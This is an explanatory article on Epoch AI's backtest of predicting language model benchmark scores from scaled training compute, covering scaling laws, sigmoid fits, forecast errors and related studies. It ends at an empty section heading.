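# Epoch AI's backtest of how predictable language model benchmark scores are

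## Why anyone tried to forecast benchmark scores from computing power

In 2023 David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence, tested whether the computing power used to train a language model is enough to forecast its scores on standard tests. He predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones and compared the predictions with the known results. In the study, which he published in January 2024, the predictions typically missed by about 6 percentage points for the average over many tasks and 18 for a single task.

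### Compute, loss and scores

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what else it can do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines a benchmark as a curated set of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of performance. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

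Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual approximation, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. PaLM, Google's 2022 model, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about eight times as much compute.

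Compute appeals to forecasters because developers set it before training starts and because it has grown fast and fairly steadily. Kearns estimates from Epoch AI's data that it has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that rate, forecasting the scores of a model trained with ten times the compute of today's largest means forecasting a little over a year ahead.

One quantity does follow compute closely. The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen: for each token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the text. Lower is better. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. In the form that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after their model, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training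 tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Scaling can't bring the loss below the constant 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. The formula gives a loss of about 2.00 with GPT-3's numbers and about 1.92 with PaLM's. That is a small drop for eight times the compute, but a developer can work it out in advance.

People choose a model for what it can do, though, and a developer can't tell from a drop in loss from 2.00 to 1.92 whether the new model can do algebra. Loss is averaged over every kind of text, while a benchmark task draws on a narrow slice of it. Kearns describes a task in modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) on which smaller models appeared incapable, and accuracy began to climb suddenly past about 10^22 FLOP. Researchers call such abilities emergent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026)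 describes extending scaling laws from loss to task scores as "substantially noisier and less reliable".

If dangerous abilities appear without warning, developers and regulators learn of them only after the model has been built. The European Union's AI Act bases its category of models with systemic risk on "high impact capabilities", and benchmarks are one way of judging those capabilities.

### BIG-Bench, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU

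Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. BIG-Bench, published in 2022, is a collection of more than 200 language tasks contributed by many researchers. BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 of them, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists how its makers chose them. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or no multiple-choice or exact-match marking. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. This last filter matters for forecasting because it selected tasks that were hard for the models of the time. The remaining tasks include ordinary language problems, such as working out dates, and more algorithmic ones, such as evaluating logical expressions. By 2025 the best models scored close to 100% on BIG-Bench Hard.

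MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is closer to a school exam. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One sample question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). Random guessing scores 25% on average. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimate that experts would score about 90%.

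MMLU also provided an early example of a score that stayed flat and then jumped. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all about what guessing would give, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. Compute rose in step with parameters because every size trained on the same number of tokens. Scores therefore stayed flat through a nearly fivefold increase in compute, then rose 18 points over the next thirteenfold increase. No model between 13 and 175 billion parameters was tested, so the climb could have been sudden or gradual, but in either case the three smaller models' scores gave no reason to expect it.

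### A poor record of forecasting by date

Professional forecasters did not do well either. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the creators of MMLU, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the four, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%.

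For June 2022, the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and about 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both so far into the tails of the forecast distributions that the forecasters had treated them as close to impossible. The other two benchmarks tested image and video recognition, and progress was slower than forecast on one and somewhat faster on the other. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter, which made the misses look worse. But Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, had no such limit in a separate forecast that Steinhardt commissioned, and it still put a MATH score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026.

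The MATH record belonged to Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due, and if it had published a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate. Size alone explains little of the jump, since the Minerva with 540 billion parameters beat the one with 62 billion by only about 7 points. Sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer added almost 17. The extra mathematical text also helped, as did prompting the model to write out its reasoning.

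Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. This time the results fell well within his range, at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. (A result at the 41st percentile means that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score.) The Hypermind forecasters, who entered their forecasts a month later, again gave far too low a probability to an MMLU score as high as the actual one. Two good forecasts from one person are limited evidence, but they suggest that forecasting benchmark scores was not hopeless.

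Steinhardt's forecast by date for MATH depended as much on what laboratories would do in the next twelve months as on what models can learn. He considered possible improvements one at a time: better ways of choosing among sampled answers, more mathematical text, a better-trained base model, and better prompting. He estimated how many important language-model papers appear in a year and put the chance that none would appear at 18%. He also considered how quickly progress on other benchmarks had slowed after the first large gains.

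Owen asked the narrower question of what score a model trained with a given amount of compute will get. Answering it doesn't require guessing when such a model will appear or who will pay for it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares release date and compute as inputs, and treats release date as a rough stand-in for both growing compute and better algorithms. Owen's question covers compute but leaves out most of the improvement in algorithms. That makes it easier to test on past models but less complete, because it largely excludes jumps like Minerva's, which owed so much to technique. Getting a date from a forecast like Owen's requires a separate forecast of how fast compute will grow.

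### Two earlier answers

Lukas Finnveden had tried something similar in 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, using the benchmark scores OpenAI had reported for eight sizes of GPT-3. Finnveden saw that plotting score against model size and extending the line would understate the gains from scaling. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for their size, so the small models scored higher than they would have with compute-efficient training.

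To get around this, Finnveden plotted scores against loss. This method assumes that two models that predict text equally well will do about equally well on tasks, whatever their size and amount of training data. Finnveden then used an older OpenAI scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach a given loss.

To compare unlike tests, Finnveden rescaled every score so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1:

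rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a four-option test with a maximum of 100%, a raw score of 43.9% becomes about 0.25. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with about four and a half for the average category, and it was the category where scores suddenly rose. So an average over all benchmarks bent sharply upwards at the end, much more than the average over categories did.

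Most categories improved at similar rates, and the full-sized GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend across smaller versions suggested. There were three exceptions. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose sharply. Finnveden thought this was because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns how to do them. The third exception was ANLI, a set of reasoning questions people wrote to fool language models. Even the largest GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it.

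Finnveden extrapolated the scores using both straight lines and sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start flat, rise steeply and level off. Scores cannot pass 100%, so the trend must eventually level off, but noisy data make it hard to predict where. Finnveden considered the sigmoids the more sensible central estimate, and concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute and, more likely than not, no more than five or six.

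PaLM was a proper test of this, because Finnveden had drawn the curves before the model existed. The April 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, reported that PaLM's average across categories fell right on the trend. PaLM scored above the curve on one suite of language-understanding tests, but below the curves for general-knowledge questions, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles. Finnveden cautioned against reading much into the average, because the weights were arbitrary and two years of better methods should have lifted PaLM above a trend drawn from GPT-3. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI reported scores for only four of the twenty-odd benchmarks. Their average was again on trend, with one score above its curve, two below and one on it.

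A May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by looking at tasks one at a time. Its author had expected some tasks to be easy for models and others hard. If so, scores that rose quickly on a task between a small and a medium model should keep rising quickly between the medium model and a large one. The test compares three models of increasing size and plots each task as a point on a graph, with the gain from small to medium on one axis and the gain from medium to large on the other.

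The first graph compared how much DeepMind's Gopher models improved on each BIG-Bench task when scaled up to 7 billion parameters with how much they improved from 7 billion to 280 billion. A task is a set of similar questions. In one, the model must say whether a sentence such as "Looking into a bright light makes my eyes water" describes a cause, a correlation or neither. The two gains were not correlated. The same was true for MMLU's subjects and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, R² was 0.04, so the first gain accounted for 4% of the variation in the second.

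The author was puzzled that the correlation was zero. Lasting differences in difficulty between tasks should produce a positive correlation. Random noise in the scores should produce a negative one, because a task on which the medium model happened to do well would show a large gain and then a small one. The two effects seemed unlikely to cancel every time. Readers suggested that raw percentages were hiding the pattern, since a 5-point gain means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. The author therefore converted Gopher's scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but the correlation stayed at zero. It turned negative only among the smallest Gopher models, which the author took as a sign that scale was not yet helping at that level and the differences were mostly noise. For the other results, the post compares progress on a task to a stock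 index, which rises over the years even though its individual movements are unpredictable.

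## How the backtest works, step by step

Owen collected existing models' scores, placed the models on a common scale of compute, fitted a curve to the smaller ones and checked it against the larger ones.

### Collecting the scores

Owen used 11 model architectures at 36 sizes. An architecture here is a family of models that share a design and differ mainly in scale, like GPT-3 in its eight sizes. The models' training compute spans a factor of 100,000.

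Most researchers lack the computing resources to train such a collection themselves, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They add that open families usually come in only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions. Many families also cover a narrow range of compute. The largest GPT-3 took about 1,400 times the compute of the smallest, and PaLM's three sizes span less than a factor of 70, based on figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Pooling families gives the curve more points and a wider range. It also tests the stronger claim that compute predicts a model's scores regardless of who trained it.

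Pooled scores aren't strictly comparable, because laboratories word their prompts differently and put different numbers of worked examples before each question. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who introduced Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, warn that their scores on one reading test can't be compared with GPT-3's for this reason. BIG-Bench reduces this problem by setting a preferred metric for each task and keeping results for many models in a public repository. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, drew 56,143 usable results from it, covering 51 models in six families. Each result includes the number of examples in the prompt.

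### Putting the models on one scale

Training compute is usually estimated as 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the 6 comes from counting two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, then tripling that to include the work of adjusting the parameters.

But models trained with the same compute can score very differently, depending on how their developers divided it between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On 62 BIG-Bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. A curve with compute as its only input would predict nearly the same score for both models, so it can't fit both.

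Owen therefore used scaled compute, which Pimpale and colleagues adopted from him. It is the least training compute that would reach a model's estimated loss if parameters and data were balanced in the best way. The estimate comes from the Chinchilla law, here with letters for its constants:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term is the parameter term, and the third is the data term. Their sum, l = L − E, is the avoidable part of the loss. The task is to find the N and D that give the same l for the least compute.

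Raising either N or D by 1% raises compute by 1%. Raising N by 1% cuts the parameter term by about α% of its size, and raising D by 1% cuts the data term by about β% of its size. At the cheapest combination the two cuts must be equal, since otherwise moving compute from one to the other would lower the loss for free. This fixes how l divides between the terms, and solving for N and D gives:

N_opt = (A(α + β) / (lβ))^(1/α)

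D_opt = (B(α + β) / (lα))^(1/β)

scaled compute = 6 × N_opt × D_opt

GPT-3, for example, has N = 175 billion and D = 300 billion. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), its parameter term is 0.061 and its data term is 0.251, so l is 0.312. Most of this avoidable loss comes from having too little text. A model would reach the same loss with the least compute if the terms were 0.141 and 0.171, which takes 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens. GPT-3's scaled compute is therefore about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of its raw compute of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

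The published constants, however, fit the original data poorly. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication that Epoch AI released a few months after Owen's study, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read 240 data points off a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They traced the poor fit to two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset, and the original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. With the published constants, the formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model with Chinchilla's budget, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. With the new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the optimum is about 20.

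The table applies both sets of constants to four models of the period.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Raw compute (FLOP) | Scaled, published constants | Scaled, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
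| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The forecasts depend on the spacing between models, so they would not change if the refitted constants moved every model by the same factor, because the curve would move with the points. Chinchilla has nearly four times Gopher's scaled compute with the published constants and a little over twice with the refitted ones. Either way, scaling separates the two models in the same direction as their scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also tested how far the Chinchilla paper's practical advice depends on details of the original analysis and found the advice robust.

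Scaled compute is closely related to Finnveden's method of plotting scores against loss. In the formulas above, it depends on a model only through l, and with the published constants l falls 30% with every tenfold rise in scaled compute. Both methods therefore assume that models with equal loss do about equally well. Owen, however, calculates losses from N and D, because developers report losses on their own text and those figures can't be compared directly. The formula gives the loss a model of that size would have reached with DeepMind's data and methods. The fit is looser for models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP, and a span of five orders of magnitude ending at the largest models of 2023 includes some of these.

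Later comparisons don't always keep this step. Polo and colleagues, who use Owen's method as a baseline for their own, put in raw compute.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Ruan and colleagues give the general form of the curve that Owen and others have used. The score depends on the logarithm of compute C through the logistic function σ, a standard sigmoid:

score = σ(a + b log C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

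This is the same as assuming that the log-odds of the score rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The number a sets where on the compute scale the score rises, and b sets how steeply.

Suppose the odds of a right answer grow fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute. Five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, might then score 4%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 96%. The gains are 13, 33, 33 and 13 points, even though the rule stays the same. A straight line through the first two scores predicts about 30% for the third model, which scores 50%. A line through the third and fourth scores predicts 117% for the fifth model.

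Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) justify the same shape in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They suppose that scores rise roughly in line with ability except where a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for a model. The transitions between these regions are gradual, which gives a sigmoid. They add that the floor and ceiling need not be 0% and 100%, since guessing raises the floor and mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below full marks.

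A floor γ can be built into the curve:

score = γ + (1 − γ) σ(a + b log C)

This serves the same purpose as Finnveden's rescaling, which set the score for guessing to 0. According to Polo and colleagues, in Owen's best-performing versions the floor was either zero or replaced by a similar offset, and a and b did not vary between families. Using the same a and b for every family makes the forecasts less accurate, because some developers get more out of their compute than others. But it lets Owen's curve predict a new model's score from only its parameters and tokens, while a curve with a separate starting point for each family can't predict anything about a family until someone has tested at least one of its models.

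Knowing the shape of the curve helps little when every model in the fit still scores near the floor. Ho and colleagues credit Owen with the observation that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part. If one model scores 1% on a task and another with ten times the compute scores 2%, continuing the log-odds line gives about 8% after a further hundredfold increase in compute. If the second model had scored 4%, the forecast would be about 41%, yet on a task with 100 questions, two lucky answers could account for that difference in its score.

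### Predicting the larger models

Owen kept the larger models' scores out of the fit and used them only to check the forecasts. If the fit had included all 36 points, those scores would have influenced a and b. A close fit would then show that a sigmoid can describe the data, but not that anyone could have predicted the largest models' scores.

Ye and colleagues' work on BIG-Bench shows how much this matters. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples in the prompt. On results set aside at random, the network's predictions had an R² of 0.95 and a root mean square error (RMSE) of 5 percentage points. A random split makes for an easy test because the network might have to predict a model's score with two examples in the prompt after seeing the same model's scores on the same task with one and three.

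They then held out every result for the largest GPT-3. R² fell to 0.70 and the error rose to 13 points. With the largest PaLM held out, R² was 0.15 and the error was 27 points. When the researchers used a tenth of PaLM's results to choose between versions of the network, without training on them, even this slight leak raised R² to 0.57. A good result on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the scores of larger models. Owen's curve wouldn't necessarily do as badly on PaLM, because the network was far more flexible than a sigmoid with two or three adjustable numbers.

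Owen measured each prediction's absolute error, the distance in percentage points between the predicted and actual score. Ignoring the sign stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out in the average. Averaging absolute errors gives large errors less weight than root-mean-square error (RMSE) does. For example, if two predictions are off by 2 and 10 points, the mean absolute error is 6 points and the RMSE is 7.2.

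He grouped the errors by how far each prediction reached beyond the compute of the models used to fit it. If the fit uses models up to 10^22 FLOP, predicting the score of a model at 10^23 is a reach of one order of magnitude, and at 10^24 it is two. Without this grouping, a method could look accurate just because most of its targets were only slightly larger than the models in the fit. The study's headline errors of 6 and 18 points are for a reach of one order of magnitude.

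The backtest splits models by compute rather than release date, so the fit can include models released after the ones it predicts. If GPT-3, from 2020, is among the models to be predicted, the smaller models in the fit can include some from 2022. Scaled compute is also based on the Chinchilla law, which dates from 2022. The backtest can therefore use knowledge that a forecaster in 2020 did not have. Pimpale and colleagues split their models by release date, which keeps later models out of the fit.

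### What compute leaves out

Two models with the same number of parameters and tokens get the same forecast. Anything else that affects scores causes error, which can be scatter around the curve or a consistent miss in one direction.

The quality of the training text mostly produces scatter, and a single correction for each family would not remove it, because how much a dataset helps depends on the task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama, and measured the loss of both on C4. At the same loss, the models did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenarios, but the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a question-answering test.

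Better algorithms tend to make the forecasts too low. The largest models are often also the newest, so they benefit from methods that the models in the fit lacked, and they score above the curve. This error is partly offset if the larger models in the fit are also newer, because the curve's slope then includes some of the gains from better methods. Forecasts can then be accurate as long as newer models are also larger, but they will be too high for a large model built with old methods and too low for a small one built with new methods.

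Scaled compute also covers only pretraining. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions, and Polo and colleagues found that this training affected instruction-following skill more than differences in model size and data did. Its effect on reasoning was mixed. A forecast from pretraining compute will therefore be too low for an instruction-tuned model on some benchmarks and about right or too high on others.

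Prompting can change a score as much as a large increase in compute can. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% with no examples in the prompt, 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. If testers prompt some models well and others badly, the scores scatter. If prompting improves over the years, newer models score above their forecasts. The test's format can also change the shape of the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. In one, scores rose and fell as loss improved, while in the other they followed a clean trend. The two sets differed in several details, including the number of answer choices.

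The software around the model matters even more when the task takes many steps. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools. The best public system using the same model, and therefore the same training compute, reached 62.2%.

Compute used for answering can account for some of that gap. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The extra attempts raise the score only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the right answer. Models can also use the compute for a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, which started the trend of training models to do this, came out in 2024, after Owen's study. The errors Owen measured include the effects of data, algorithms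 and prompting, as far as these varied among his 36 models. They can't include the effect of long reasoning, which would put newer models above the curve.

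## How large the errors were, and why single tasks are harder

Owen's forecasts across one order of magnitude in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Individual tasks were still more predictable than chance.

If the forecast is 60%, the actual score might be 54% or 66% with a typical error of 6 points, but 42% or 78% with a typical error of 18 points. On a task with two possible answers, 42% is worse than guessing, while 78% is fairly competent. An 18-point error is as large as the gain on MMLU from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the 175-billion-parameter version.

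If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about four in ten would be larger than the average. To include nine results in ten, the forecaster would then need a range of about 48% to 72% for the whole benchmark, and 23% to 97% for the single task.

### Averaging cancels part of the error

Part of the difference arises because forecasts that are too high for some tasks and too low for others partly cancel out in the average. If forecasts for 23 tasks each missed by 18 points and the misses were independent, their average would miss by about 18/√23, or 4 points. This is only an illustration, because the two published errors come from different task sets. The 6-point error is for the 23-task subset, which leaves out the smallest tasks, so the tasks behind the 18-point error may include noisier ones.

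Independence is also a generous assumption. A model trained on unusually good text may beat its forecasts on most tasks at once, and averaging can't cancel a miss that all the tasks share. If each task has a typical error e, and the errors of any two tasks have a correlation ρ, then the average over n tasks has a typical error of

e × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With e = 18 and n = 23, a correlation of ρ = 0.07 raises the error of the average from 4 points to 6. Adding more tasks would then help little, because the error can't fall below e√ρ, which is 4.8 points.

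Kearns found a much higher correlation in a related setting. Kearns fitted a sigmoid to the scores of 4,395 open models on each of 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with the number of parameters as the only input. The differences between actual and fitted scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between tasks. With that correlation, the formula gives an error of 13 points for the average, about twice what Owen found. But the number of parameters doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on, and a model trained on far more text than other models will tend to score above the fitted curves on many tasks. Scaled compute accounts for the amount of text, so Owen's errors should be less correlated.

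Averaging also reduces the effect of chance in which questions a test contains. Most tasks in Kearns's data have 250 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 0.6 points for the full benchmark of 6,511 questions.

One very noisy task can make an average unreliable, however, so *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) leaves the COPA benchmark out of its average. COPA has only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with at most 2 points for the other benchmarks. In an average of nine benchmarks, COPA would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance.

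A standard error of 3 points is far too small to explain an 18-point miss directly, but noise of that size in the scores used for the fit can shift the forecast by much more than 3 points.

### Forecasting from the flat part of the curve

On a task where guessing scores about 0%, suppose one model scores 5% and another with ten times the compute scores 8%. The log-odds line then gives about 13% for a third model with ten times the compute of the second. If the first two had scored 3% and 10%, it would give about 29%. For a fourth model with ten times the compute of the third, the forecasts are 19% in the first case and 59% in the second.

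On a 100-question test, scores this low have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the pairs can barely be told apart. The forecaster therefore has little basis for predicting which tasks models will soon mostly pass and which they will still mostly fail.

Multiple-choice tests make this worse. With four options, the same pairs, measured above the guessing floor, correspond to raw scores of about 29% and 31%, or 27% and 33%. The standard error is now about 4.5 points because lucky guesses add noise. The forecasts for the third model are 34% and 46%.

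Fitting the curve to more models reduces this noise, but it can't help much if none of them does much better than guessing. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, ten model variants trained with 10^20 FLOP averaged 50.8% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%. A sigmoid fitted to those scores could start to rise at almost any larger amount of compute.

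An average over many tasks is less likely to be on the flat part of the curve. If different tasks start to improve at different amounts of compute, then at most scales some of them are already improving. The average therefore climbs more gradually than any single task, which gives the forecaster a slope to extrapolate. The advantage is smaller for BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks were all hard for the models of the time.

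### The zero correlation of 2022

Single tasks are more predictable than chance, but the 2022 post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* found no correlation between a task's gain from a small to a medium model and its gain from the medium to a large one. One reason for the difference is that comparing two gains is a weaker test than fitting a curve through many models.

Noise in the medium model's score raises one gain and lowers the other, which pushes the correlation between the gains down. If the scores contained only noise, in equal amounts, the correlation would be −0.5.

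Commenters on the post thought the scores were very noisy. Many MMLU subjects have only around 100 questions, and a model trained again with a different random seed would get somewhat different scores. One commenter objected that a single pair of models is a sample of one, however many tasks appear on the graph. Splitting the tasks into individual questions would add thousands of points without adding any models.

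The post's author replied with a simulation of 60 tasks that varied the ratio of noise to real differences between tasks. High noise gave negative correlations, and a correlation of exactly zero was unusual.

This reply rules out pure noise, so the data must have contained some signal. As another commenter pointed out, a correlation near zero implies about enough signal to offset the noise. On a 100-question test with scores near 50%, the standard error is 5 points. Signal and noise would then cancel if tasks had lasting differences of about 5 points in how much they gained at each step. It would still be odd for them to cancel in every comparison.

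The shape of the curves offers another explanation, because the correlation between successive gains depends on where the tasks are on their curves, even when the curves predict every score perfectly. For example, a sigmoid might pass through 4%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 96% at successive tenfold increases in compute. If three tasks follow it exactly but start at different points, three models could score 4%, 17% and 50% on the first task, 17%, 50% and 83% on the second, and 50%, 83% and 96% on the third. The correlation across tasks between the first and second gains is then −0.5. Adding one task that starts a step earlier and one that starts a step later changes it to about 0.3.

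One commenter made a similar argument by sorting tasks into three states: near the floor, improving fast, or on a plateau. The two gains are positively correlated only if the medium model is in the fast-improving state. Few tasks will be in that state if they pass through it quickly compared with the gaps between models. This is plausible because the Gopher models with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters differ by a factor of 40 in compute.

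Converting scores to log-odds should straighten out a sigmoid, but the author found that this changed nothing. For MMLU, the author also subtracted 14 percentage points before converting, because that was the lowest score of any model on any subject. Guessing scores 25%, so this left part of the flat stretch near the floor in the data. Another commenter rescaled PaLM's scores to fit between an estimated floor and ceiling, which made the correlation somewhat stronger, but it was still "confusingly low". None of these explanations fully accounts for the result, and three models per comparison are too few to choose between them.

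Scores can be predictable even if the gains between models aren't. If the medium model scores 80% on one task and 20% on another, the large model will probably also do better on the first. Forecasters can use that difference to predict scores, but the post's test leaves it out because it measures only gains.

### How many tasks follow a trend

Results from Ye and colleagues indicate how much these lasting differences matter. Their simplest method predicted a BIG-Bench score by adding together an overall average, an adjustment for the model and an adjustment for the task. This method accounted for 71% of the variance in randomly held-out results, compared with 95% for their neural network.

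A harder test held out every result for certain model families on certain tasks. The neural network was trained on those families' results on other tasks, and on other families' results on those tasks. R² fell to 86%, with a root mean square error of about 8 points. A developer faces the same problem when estimating a new family's scores on some tasks from its results on others.

The network also did almost as well on tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent as on the rest, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.95 on randomly held-out results. It could often learn about a jump from a similar model, or from the same model with a different number of examples in its prompt. So a sudden rise in scores isn't necessarily hard to predict once some model has shown it. Predicting the rise before any model has shown it is much harder, as the network's large errors on the biggest PaLM suggest. When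 the network was wrong on unfamiliar combinations, it often predicted too high a score, including jumps that did not happen.

Errors also vary widely from task to task. In Kearns's data, model size explained 52% of the variance on Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. Kearns then fitted curves to the lowest 80% of scores on each task and used them to predict the top 20%. Temporal Sequences alone accounted for more than a third of the total squared error across the 19 tasks. If Owen's errors were similarly uneven, the 18-point figure would overstate the error on many tasks and greatly understate it on a few.

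Lourie and colleagues were more pessimistic after examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The researchers therefore classed sigmoid-like "breakthrough" tasks as irregular, because such curves are hard to extrapolate. Owen's method assumes a sigmoid, so it could in principle handle these tasks, although it would still struggle before scores began to rise. It can't handle the other irregular tasks well, since their scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped around or showed no trend.

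Some tasks may look irregular only because the models tested are too similar. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models with a narrow range of losses, but the trend was clearer in another set with a wider range.

The scoring rule can also make a task's score harder to predict. If an answer has ten tokens and every one must be right, raising the accuracy on each token from 80% to 90% raises the score from about 11% to 35%, assuming that mistakes are independent. With partial credit, the score would rise more steadily. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from later research that a careful choice of metric can reduce some of the irregularity but can't eliminate it.

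Single tasks can be much more predictable under controlled conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained their own models at Apple with one architecture, one mixture of data and 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted a separate curve to each of 12 popular benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 points and ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

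Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated somewhat less far than Owen and used different benchmarks, so the errors of 2 and 18 points aren't directly comparable. But the size of the gap suggests that many of Owen's large misses came from pooling models built in different ways, or from tasks still near the floor. Krajewski and colleagues avoided the first problem by training every model the same way. They reduced the second by excluding scores less than 5 points above guessing from the fit, because those scores varied too much. Someone trying to forecast when models will first manage a task can't exclude scores near the floor, because they are the only ones available.

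## Whether later models and methods bear it out

The main later tests change Owen's procedure instead of repeating it on newer models. They replace compute with another input, predict scores only for the best models, or split the data by date.

### Measured ability in place of compute

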